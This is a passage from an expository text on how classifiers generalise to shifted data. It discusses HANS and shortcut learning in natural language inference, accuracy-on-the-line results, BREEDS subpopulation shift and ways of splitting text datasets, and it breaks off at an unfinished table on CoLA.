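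Losses over time may have been milder partly because the two models in that comparison shared training data. Both trained on the same early months, and the better-informed model also trained on later ones. In the other comparisons, the two models trained on separate groups or regions. This difference does not explain why a model trained on another user group won only 2% of comparisons when the prompts were fairly similar. Seegmiller and Preum report a random baseline for the similarity scores but none for the loss rates, so it is unclear how much of the 87% comes from the change of users. Training two models on different random samples of the same prompts and having GPT-4o compare them would provide that baseline.

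## One training set, many test sets: natural language inference

Calderon and colleagues moved classifiers between genres of MultiNLI, where every annotator had followed the same instructions. In another kind of experiment, researchers keep the training set fixed and test each classifier on several datasets that different groups built for the same task. Natural language inference has many such datasets, so researchers can test whether a classifier that does well on one new dataset also does well on another, and how well in-domain accuracy predicts its performance. Each example in these datasets pairs a sentence called the premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis, which may or may not follow from it.

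### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", even though it contains every word of the hypothesis. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis gets this pair wrong. It would get the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor" right, but only because of the shared words.

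*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test set to expose this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. In the subsequence version, a classifier accepts any hypothesis that appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words, so it takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced". In the constituent version, it accepts any hypothesis that is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, so it takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

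McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs in which the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 in which it gives the wrong one, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a classifier could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from how crowd workers wrote the pairs and not from any one genre.

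They wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each version of the shortcut, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates, so a classifier that always follows it scores 50%. They chose verbs that were reasonably common in MultiNLI so that unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a failure.

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84.1% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, its accuracy averaged 98% over the templates where the hypothesis follows from the premise and 12% over those where it does not. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", its accuracy was 0%. The two averages combine to about 55%, so a classifier that follows the shortcut almost everywhere can score slightly above 50% on HANS overall, and such a score does not show that the classifier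 is guessing at random.

HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% on it, while workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MultiNLI. The HANS workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) and when it did not (77%), so the shortcut probably does not explain their errors.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MultiNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4%). To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they left some out of the added data and tested on those. BERT got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any. However, it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow. It had probably learned a new shortcut, because the hypothesis does not follow in any of the passive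 examples left in the added data.

### One classifier on seven new datasets

HANS is one of eight datasets in Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT (Meta, 2022) and OLMo2 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024). The training data were 128 examples from either MultiNLI or SNLI, a large dataset based on image captions. Each model read a premise and a hypothesis and answered yes or no. Boglioni and colleagues removed pairs labelled "neutral" because annotators of different datasets had followed different policies on them. With two possible answers left, guessing scores 50%.

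Each model was tested on the seven datasets it had not trained on. One is either SNLI or MultiNLI, whichever was not used for training. Three others are ordinary: SciTail, which comes from science exams; WNLI, which tests what a pronoun refers to; and RTE, a general inference set. The remaining three are adversarial: HANS; ANLI, for which people wrote pairs in several rounds to fool existing models; and PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, often in a different order. The table shows results for the largest model of each family after training on SNLI, averaged over three runs.

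| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models perform about equally in-domain, with OPT-30B 2 points ahead on MultiNLI. Out of domain, OPT-30B leads by 16 points on SciTail but trails by 20 on PAWS, where it does no better than guessing. A paper could have used any of these out-of-domain datasets as its only one, and its conclusion about which model is more robust would have depended on that choice.

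With so few training examples, chance also has a large effect on accuracy. OLMo2-13B scored 80.4% on SNLI, 10 points below the smaller OLMo2-7B. Across runs of OLMo2-32B trained on MultiNLI, accuracy varied by about 12 points on MultiNLI and about 25 on SNLI.

### Partial correlation

Boglioni and colleagues asked whether models that do well on one new dataset also tend to do well on another. Fine-tuning improves a model at the task as a whole, so most of its scores rise together. A correlation between scores on the two datasets across checkpoints (copies of the model saved at many points during fine-tuning) would therefore mainly reflect this general improvement.

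Partial correlation removes the part of each score that in-domain accuracy predicts. Let s_t be the in-domain accuracy at checkpoint t and s_t^A the accuracy on dataset A.

1. Fit a curve f^A that predicts the accuracy on A from the in-domain accuracy, using all checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the residual e_t^A = s_t^A − f^A(s_t), which is how much better or worse the model did on A than its in-domain accuracy predicts.
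3. Do the same for dataset B.
4. Correlate the residuals for A with the residuals for B.

The residual is similar to effective robustness, but it compares checkpoints of one model, while Taori and colleagues compared different models. An invented example with four checkpoints and a straight-line prediction shows how much difference the procedure can make.

| In-domain | Score on A | Predicted | Residual | Score on B | Predicted | Residual |
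|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |

Both scores rise throughout, and their ordinary correlation is 0.85. The partial correlation is −1, because whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the real partial correlations. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations did not grow stronger in larger models, and training on MultiNLI gave similar results to training on SNLI. They conclude that several test sets are needed to support a claim about a model's ability to generalise.

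The table of accuracies already supports that advice. The partial correlations are harder to interpret. They compare checkpoints of one model, so they cannot be used to judge whether models that do well on HANS also tend to do well on PAWS. Many of them also involve a test set on which the model had learned almost nothing. After training on SNLI, OPT-2.7B was within 1.5 points of guessing on WNLI, HANS, ANLI and PAWS, and 18 of the 21 pairs of test sets include at least one of these four. When a model is guessing on a test set, its residuals there are mostly noise or reflect changes in how often it answers yes, so one would not expect any particular correlation with its residuals on other test sets.

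This objection is weaker for OLMo2-32B, which scored above 60% on every test set after training on SNLI, but larger models showed no clearer pattern. Still, neighbouring checkpoints are usually very similar, so three training runs provide fewer independent observations than checkpoints. I expect more runs would remove at least some of the disagreement between models.

The study has other limits, most of which Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge. It covers a single task, and 128 examples is a tiny fraction of SNLI's 570,000. They also could not establish whether the test sets were in either family's pretraining data. Their checks were mostly inconclusive but suggest that the models had not simply memorised the answers. OLMo2 is the newer family, and some of its lead on PAWS or WNLI could come from having those test sets in its pretraining data.

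### Which test sets are still hard?

Classifiers trained on full datasets do much better on some of these tests. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the combinations of training and test sets that 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 used, and kept 101 of them. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets.

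In 14 of the combinations that papers had used as out-of-domain tests, at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost at most 3 points on the new data. A small model was enough in most of these cases. Gupta and colleagues argue that more work on these 14 is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. Sentiment and inference had the least room for improvement, while nearly all combinations for claim verification and paraphrase identification were still difficult.

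The criterion is fairly lenient. Only the best of 19 models has to pass, and a fall from 91% to 88% raises the number of errors by a third. The criterion also measures only the source drop, so some of the 14 combinations could have a large target drop that it misses, as happened with detectors of machine-written text.

Many challenge sets, which researchers design to make classifiers fail, remained hard. Gupta and colleagues reported the best result on each set among models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy. The table compares these results with BERT's from 2019, which are averaged over McCoy and colleagues' templates. The best model may differ from row to row.

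| Part of HANS | BERT (2019) | Best model (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 56% | 98.9% |
| Subsequence | 52% | 70.3% |
| Constituent | 58% | 71.2% |

By 2023, the best classifier was nearly always right on the first part of HANS, which tests distinctions such as who paid whom. But when the hypothesis appeared word for word inside the premise, the best results were more than 20 points below the same models' in-domain accuracy. A researcher who tested only the first part would have concluded that the problem was solved. On the last round of ANLI, the best accuracy was 49.6%, a drop of 42.5 points.

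Test sets designed to be hard are not always hard. The best accuracy on Breaking NLI, another inference challenge set, was 97.9%, and sentiment classifiers lost only about 2 points on film reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion.

Gupta and colleagues also trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T5-11B, on WANLI, an inference dataset they consider higher in quality than MultiNLI or SNLI. The model's accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS. Its in-domain accuracy was only 78.3%, which makes a small drop easier to achieve, but the result agrees with McCoy and colleagues' finding that a classifier's performance on HANS depends heavily on whether the shortcut works on the training data.

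### Does in-domain accuracy predict out-of-domain accuracy?

If the models that do best in-domain also do best elsewhere, developers can choose between models without any out-of-domain data. D'Amour and colleagues found almost no relation between MultiNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy, but their 100 classifiers were all within one point of each other on MultiNLI, so there was little variation to correlate with HANS accuracy.

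In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models with very different in-domain accuracies, on images only. Like Taori and colleagues, they found that plotting accuracy on the new data against in-domain accuracy often puts the models almost exactly on a line, in this case after rescaling both accuracies with the probit function (Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution). The line explained 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models for CIFAR-10 and a newly collected version of it, and 98.4% across 162 models for satellite images from later years. Training for longer, changing the settings or using more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

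A simple model explains how such a line can arise. Suppose an input is a list of d numbers, the label y is +1 or −1, and the numbers are normally distributed around μy with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up, and predicts the sign of the total. If θ has length 1, then

Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

In the new data, let the mean be αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and let the standard deviation be γσ. Substituting these gives

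Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is close to zero and all classifiers fall near a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% in-domain accuracy would score about 82% on the new data, and one with 95% would score about 88%.

The line can also fail because of the last term. If someone picks Δ with knowledge of the classifiers, θ·Δ need not be small, and Miller and colleagues note that the relation can then be far from linear. McCoy and colleagues chose the HANS sentences in this way, to defeat a shortcut that they expected classifiers to use. Of the two older models they tested, ESIM beat SPINN by 10 points on MultiNLI (77.3% to 67.0%), but on the HANS templates where the hypothesis does not follow, SPINN averaged 6% and ESIM 1%. BERT did best on both,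 so the order did not fully reverse, and a handful of models is too few to establish a trend.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions among images too. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation, but it explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. In some cases, such as photographs from wildlife cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

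### When the relation reverses

Higher in-domain accuracy can also go with lower out-of-domain accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in several real datasets. They argue that earlier studies could have missed it because they compared a biased selection of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one possible cause. Noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and so can shortcuts.

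Shortcuts are common in text datasets, yet classifiers' accuracy on the original data often correlates positively with their accuracy on new data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the test sets. A shortcut harms a classifier only if it stops working in the new data. If it works just as well there, a classifier that relies on it gains accuracy on both datasets. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a shortcut, and show that the positive correlation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still show the correlation, so they consider these benchmarks unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts.

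The genres of MultiNLI are a likely example, because they probably all share the word-overlap shortcut. But if the shortcut also holds in the texts users submit, the positive line is the correct forecast. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt about question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* They compare scores on new datasets with direct tests for known faults.

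In-domain accuracy and accuracy on new data can also be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on part of it. Suppose model 1 scores 80% in-domain and model 2 scores 90%. On one half of the new data, model 1 scores 70% and model 2 scores 90%. On the other half, model 1 scores 60% and model 2 scores 50%. Over the whole set, model 2 still scores higher, at 70% to model 1's 65%.

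Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts in seven benchmark settings. The one text setting used the toxicity labels of CivilComments. They trained 710 models, from BERT to GPT-2, and recorded which comments each one labelled correctly. They then used an optimisation program to search for a subset of a given size, drawn from the out-of-domain comments, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with in-domain accuracy. They chose the subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

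About 25,000 of the 52,823 comments formed a subset with a correlation of around −0.3. Two comparisons suggest that this negative correlation is more than an artefact of the search, although a program that searches for one will tend to find it. Across the benchmarks, random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had a weak one, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. Testing on separate models also guards against choosing a subset where the correlation is negative only for the models used to select it, though all of the models had trained on the same comments.

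A correlation of −0.3 is modest, accounting for only about 9% of the variation between models. For nearly half of the CivilComments test set, picking the model with the best in-domain accuracy would have been slightly worse than picking one at random, even though doing so improved the average over all the comments. The effect was stronger in chest X-rays, where the correlation was 0.86 over all the images from a new source but −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of them.

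## Image classes split so that training and test subtypes never overlap

The inference datasets differed in many ways at once. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) avoided this by taking the training and test images from the same dataset and changing only which subtypes of each class the training data contained. For example, a classifier might have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs when the only dogs in its training data were poodles and terriers.

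### How the split works

Santurkar and colleagues used ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are specific enough to include individual dog breeds. They grouped these classes into broader ones and treated the original classes as subtypes, so nobody had to label the images again.

1. Correct the hierarchy. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, which is not always how things look. WordNet groups umbrellas with roofs as "coverings", gives some entries several parents, and has a branch for dogs 25 times as large as its branch for cats. Santurkar and colleagues edited it by hand so that it grouped objects by appearance, gave each a single parent and put equally specific categories at the same depth. They removed classes that did not fit.
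2. Choose a level. A high level gives broad categories such as "mammal", and a lower one gives "dog", "bear" and "ape".
3. Take the categories at that level as the classes, and draw the same number of subtypes for each. In one of the tasks, "dog" gets four breeds.
4. Divide each class's subtypes at random between training and test. For "dog", bloodhounds and Pekinese went into the training data, and Great Pyrenees and papillons into the test data.

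The correct label is "dog" for all four breeds, and the classifier never receives the breed names. Source accuracy is accuracy on new photographs of the training subtypes, and target accuracy is accuracy on subtypes absent from training. Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks this way.

| Task | Classes | Subtypes per class | Examples of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, furniture |
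| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | dog, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, hat |

Dividing the subtypes at random also reduces the problem of unequal difficulty that Calderon and colleagues later described. Neither half should be systematically harder, so the source drop and the target drop should be about equal on average. A particular split can still be uneven, especially in Living-17 and Non-living-26, which have only two subtypes per class on each side.

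The training and test subtypes differ less in some classes than in others. In Non-living-26, the training images for "digital computer" include laptops and the test images include notebooks, which are nearly the same thing. In Entity-30, the training images for "fruit" show strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, while the test images include acorns, buckeyes and corn. Entity-30 also has a "vegetable" class, so a classifier that labels corn a vegetable is marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

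### How far accuracy fell

Santurkar and colleagues trained six image networks on the source subtypes using standard methods. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer design. The last column gives target accuracy after they retrained only the network's last layer on target images.

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
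| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points. On Non-living-26, it fell from 88% to 42%, which is still far above the roughly 4% expected from guessing.

Designs with higher source accuracy tended to have higher target accuracy and to keep a larger share of their source accuracy. Miller and colleagues found a similar positive relation across many other image datasets. But the trend depends on including much older designs such as AlexNet. Three versions of ResNet scored 58.2%, 59.7% and 58.2% on the target images of Living-17, each with a margin of error of more than 2 points.

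Accuracy on the source subtypes was fairly even across classes, but the drop on unseen subtypes varied widely. Santurkar and colleagues could not tell whether the classes with large drops were broader or the networks were more sensitive to changes within them.

### The human baseline

Santurkar and colleagues gave a version of the task to crowd workers to check whether people could tell from the pictures that the new subtypes belonged with the old ones. If people could not, we could learn little about a classifier from its failure. Each worker saw 20 training images from each of two classes, without the class names, and then sorted 12 more images into the two groups. These images showed either new subtypes or, as a control, those in the training images. The researchers paired every class with three others chosen at random, and three workers did each task.

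The workers were only slightly less accurate on the target subtypes. On Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the confidence interval. The workers also did better on these classes than on classes taken directly from WordNet, which supports the decision to edit the hierarchy by hand.

For a fair comparison, Santurkar and colleagues gave DenseNet-121, their best network, the same two-way choice by checking which of the two classes it gave the higher probability. It beat the workers on source images but lost to them on target images, so its advantage on the source images did not predict its performance on the target images. The target images therefore contain enough information for higher accuracy than the network achieved.

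The test does not show that people generalise better than the network from the same examples. Santurkar and colleagues withheld the class names so that workers would rely on the pictures rather than prior knowledge, but anyone shown a group of dogs and a group of crabs will recognise both. People will also have seen many breeds of dog before, while the network had trained, among dogs, only on bloodhounds and Pekinese.

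The random pairing also made the workers' task easy. In Living-17, only two of the 16 possible partners for "dog" are wolves or foxes, so the workers rarely faced the closest distinctions, which the network has to make whenever it chooses among all 17 classes. The comparison favours neither side, because the network got the same two-way choices, but it does not show how much accuracy people would lose on the full task.

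### What retraining the last layer shows

The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class. A network could fail on papillons because its features do not distinguish them from other animals, or because the last layer gives useful features the wrong weights.

To separate these causes, Santurkar and colleagues kept the earlier layers of each source-trained network fixed and retrained the last layer on labelled images of the target subtypes. For ResNet-50, this recovered from 58% (Entity-13) to 81% (Living-17) of the lost accuracy. Features learned from bloodhounds and Pekinese therefore contain much of the information needed to recognise other dogs, but the original last layer did not use it well.

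The retrained networks still did worse than networks trained entirely on the target subtypes, so some useful features were missing too. The remaining gap may be slightly larger than it appears, because Santurkar and colleagues chose the last layer's learning rate by its accuracy on the test images. After retraining, the network's accuracy also no longer measures performance on unlabelled subtypes, since the last layer has trained on thousands of labelled examples of them.

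The splits also varied in how closely related the two halves of each class were. In the easier splits, the training and test subtypes share a parent in the hierarchy, as two kinds of terrier might. In the harder ones, they come from separate branches, so the training dogs might all be terriers and the test dogs all hounds. Accuracy on the training subtypes was about the same for all splits, but accuracy on the test subtypes was much lower for the harder ones. After the last layer was retrained, accuracy on the test subtypes was similar whichever split a network had trained on.

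The distance between subtypes therefore mainly affected how well the original last layer worked, not how useful the features were. Because this distance affects accuracy, the 34-point drop on Living-17, measured on one random split, could be considerably larger or smaller with a different choice of breeds and species.

### Attempts to reduce the drop

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether several training methods that make networks less sensitive to artificial changes in an image also help with new subtypes. Adversarial training makes small changes to each training image, chosen to cause as much error as possible. Other methods add random noise to every pixel or hide a random rectangle. Stylised training repaints the images in different artistic styles so that texture becomes less useful and shape more useful. The table shows the results on Living-17 for ResNet-18, a smaller version of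 ResNet-50.

| Training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 58.2% | 83.4% |
| Hidden rectangles | 93.1% | 59.6% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial (milder version) | 90.4% | 55.8% | 83.0% |
| Pixel noise | 80.1% | 46.2% | 77.3% |
| Stylised images | 79.2% | 44.0% | 72.7% |

No method raised target accuracy by more than 1.4 points on any task, and gains of this size are within the margins of error. Pixel noise and stylised images lowered target accuracy by 7 to 16 points, though Santurkar and colleagues did little tuning and expected a better noise level to do less harm. They suggest that texture may be an important cue in these tasks, which would explain the poor results with stylised images.

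"BREEDS: Benchmarks for Subpopulation Shift" describes the benefits of adversarial training and of hiding rectangles of the training images as small but real. It bases this on relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy and so also rises when source accuracy falls. On Entity-30, a stronger form of adversarial training raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy from 57.3% to 58.9%, even though target accuracy fell slightly, from 51.2% to 51.0%. The evidence for adversarial training is a little better after retraining the last layer. The milder version then raised ResNet-50's target accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but it did not help ResNet-18 on any task.

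The hierarchy can also be used in training. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, trained networks to predict a broad category first and then narrower ones. If a network got the broad category of an image wrong, its later layers did not train on that image. The aim was to teach the network what mammals have in common and not just what two breeds look like. The method improved accuracy on new subtypes by up to 3%, and the remaining mistakes tended to be closer to the right answer in the hierarchy. The accuracy gain is small compared with the drops in the original experiment.

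### Pretrained networks and subtypes that were no longer new

Pretraining helped much more. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to train a ResNet-50 already pretrained with MoCo-v2, a method that learns features from unlabelled images. The three were fine-tuning, which adjusts every layer; linear probing, which trains only a new last layer; and linear probing followed by fine-tuning. All three used labels only for the source subtypes. The table includes the 2020 ResNet-50, which had no pretraining.

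| Method | Living-17 source | Living-17 target | Entity-30 source | Entity-30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining (2020) | 92.4% | 58.2% | 89.3% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| Linear probing | 96.5% | 82.2% | 90.6% | 63.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 97.8% | 82.6% | 93.7% | 62.3% |

On Living-17, the best target accuracy was 24 points higher than in 2020. However, the network was pretrained on unlabelled images from ImageNet, which also supplies every BREEDS subtype, so those images included Great Pyrenees and papillons. These scores measure how well the network applies the label "dog" to breeds that were unlabelled in training, which is easier than recognising breeds that were absent from it.

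Even with unlabelled pictures of the test subtypes, the best target accuracy on Entity-30 was 27 points below the same network's source accuracy. Part of the remaining drop may come from missing information about which subtypes belong to each class, since unlabelled pictures cannot establish that corn counts as a fruit in this task.

#### Why adjusting every layer can hurt

Fine-tuning gave higher source accuracy than linear probing on both tasks, but lower target accuracy. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explain this with a simplified network. A small numerical version has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and makes the prediction

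v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Let b₁ and b₂ stand for the pretrained features, and v for the last layer. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the training subtypes x₂ is always zero, but in the new subtypes it takes other values.

Linear probing changes only v, which reaches 1, so the network is correct on old and new subtypes alike. Fine-tuning also changes b₁, but b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero throughout the training data and b₂ therefore has no effect on the error. If v starts at 0 and training proceeds in very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 1, which gives b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network is then exactly right on the training subtypes, but it multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1, because v has adapted to the larger b₁ while b₂ has not changed.

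Real subtypes are not separated this neatly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%. Probing before fine-tuning provides better evidence. It starts v close to the right value, so the features should change less, and they moved less than a tenth as far as with fine-tuning alone. Target accuracy was about the same as with probing alone.

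Linear probing did better than fine-tuning only when the pretrained features were good. With features from an older and weaker version of the pretraining method, target accuracy on Living-17 was 71% after fine-tuning and 66% after linear probing. Source accuracy after fine-tuning was 96%, close to the 97% reached with the better features, so source accuracy alone would not have revealed most of the benefit of better pretraining. The good features also came from pretraining that included the test subtypes, so it is unclear whether linear probing would still do better if those subtypes were absent from pretraining.

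### Adding labelled images of the new subtypes

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a ResNet-50 on the source subtypes and then fine-tuned it on a small labelled set of images of the new subtypes. On Living-17 and Entity-30, fine-tuning only a middle block of layers gave better accuracy on the new subtypes than fine-tuning the whole network. The earliest block was the best one to fine-tune for blurred or noisy images, and the last layer was best for shortcuts such as the background in Waterbirds.

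Lee and colleagues argue that new subtypes alter intermediate features, such as object shapes and parts, and leave most other features unchanged. This may also be why retraining only the last layer was not enough in the original BREEDS experiment. But the network Lee and colleagues used was also pretrained on ImageNet, so the subtypes it adapted to were already in its pretraining data.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, mixed labelled target images into the source data. They consider this more realistic than complete separation because real training sets usually contain at least a few examples of every group. They used Entity-30 and trained only a linear classifier on fixed pretrained features. Adding images equal to 1% of the source data would mean adding about 1,650, or 55 per class.

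Simply adding the images to the pool improved target accuracy very slowly as their share grew. Training on them alone improved it faster. The mixed pool contains so many more source images that they largely determine the classifier.

The best method kept all the images but gave them different weights. Maity and colleagues used unlabelled target images to find weights that made the labelled pool resemble the target data. An image x with label y gets the weight

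ω(x, y) = exp(θ_y · T(x) + α_y)

T(x) is the image's list of features, and the method chooses a vector θ_y and a number α_y for each class. Because these differ between classes, the weights can reflect a change in how images relate to labels, not just in which images are common. The method therefore gives more weight to the added target images and to source images that resemble them. It matched or beat training on the added images alone at every share tested, and improved on ordinary training even when the pool contained no target images.

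This last result suggests that some source subtypes are much more useful than others for learning to classify the new ones. The same doubt about pretraining applies here, because the features come from SwAV, another method that learns from unlabelled images, and its standard version also uses ImageNet.

Adapting a classifier with unlabelled target images is less reliable when the class proportions also change. BREEDS keeps the classes roughly balanced. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the class proportions in the target data of 14 datasets, including all four BREEDS tasks, and tested 13 popular methods that adapt a classifier with unlabelled data. Across the datasets, these methods often helped when the proportions stayed the same, but tended to do worse than an unadapted classifier when the proportions changed severely. Balancing the training data and then correcting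 for the estimated target proportions often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points.

A developer also cannot rely on unlabelled images to measure the drop precisely. In one comparison in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), the best estimates were off by an average of 8 to 10 points on the new subtypes of Entity-13, Entity-30 and Living-17.

### Could the same split be made with text?

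Santurkar and colleagues say their method can be applied to any dataset with a meaningful class structure, including text. A brief search for a text benchmark built this way from topic or intent labels found only image papers, though one may exist. Text researchers have more often split training and test data by author, source or cluster of similar documents.

A text version would be simple to construct. Suppose a company labels customer messages by specific problem and groups the problems into broader classes such as "delivery" and "payment". The training data for "delivery" could contain messages about late and lost parcels, and the test data messages about damaged parcels and wrong addresses. Someone would first have to correct the hierarchy, as with WordNet, because companies often group problems by the department that handles them, so one class might contain messages that share no wording.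 They could then test whether human readers can assign the new messages to the right class from examples alone.

Pretraining would be harder to control in a text version, as it is in other text experiments. Santurkar and colleagues could train a good image classifier on the source subtypes alone, but a language model's pretraining data almost certainly include complaints about damaged parcels. A text experiment would therefore resemble the 2022 tests with pretrained networks more than the original from 2020, because the model would already have seen the new subtypes, though without labels. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to remove those subtypes from the pretraining data, which is much more expensive than splitting a labelled dataset.

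## Splitting a text dataset so that training and test differ

Researchers can apply the idea behind BREEDS to an existing text dataset by splitting it so that the training and test sets differ in a chosen way. The usual random split works well when examples are independent, but text tends to come in clusters. For example, one person writes many reviews, one article contains many sentences, and one online argument produces many comments on the same subject.

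Suppose an author contributed n examples and a developer puts a random 10% of the data in the test set. A test example has no companion by the same author in the training set only if the author's other n − 1 examples all landed in the test set too, so for a large dataset

P(same author in training) ≈ 1 − 0.1^(n−1)

If a random split puts 90% of examples in the training set, a test example whose author wrote two examples has a 90% chance of sharing that author with the training set. If the author wrote three, the chance is 99%. The same calculation applies to examples from the same article or discussion thread. A random split therefore mostly measures accuracy on more text by the same people about the same things.

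Labels also cluster by annotator. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did well on examples from annotators who were common in the training data but failed on examples from annotators absent from it.

Large language models can also benefit from near-copies. In the 2026 experiment on climate disclosures, similarly worded examples in the prompt helped far more when the test text came from the same source as the examples than when it came from another. Testing on a random split of the first source would have shown only the larger gain.

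### By source: whole publications held out

*Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced CoLA, a collection of 10,657 English sentences that linguists had used as examples in 23 publications. The task is to decide whether a sentence is acceptable English. "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" is acceptable, and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" is not. Most of the labels are the judgements of the linguists who published the examples.

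The training set has 8,551 sentences from 17 of the publications. One test set has 530 other sentences from the same 17, and a second has 533 from the remaining six, which include a textbook and articles on narrow topics such as the passive. The first test set shows whether a classifier has memorised particular sentences, and the second whether it has adapted too closely to particular publications and the constructions they discuss.

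About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that accepts every sentence is about 70% accurate. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between predicted and true labels, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their classifiers are recurrent networks, which BERT soon replaced. Most were first trained to tell real sentences from scrambled or computer-generated ones.

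| Method | Training on CoLA | MCC, same publications | MCC, new publications |
|---|---|---|---|
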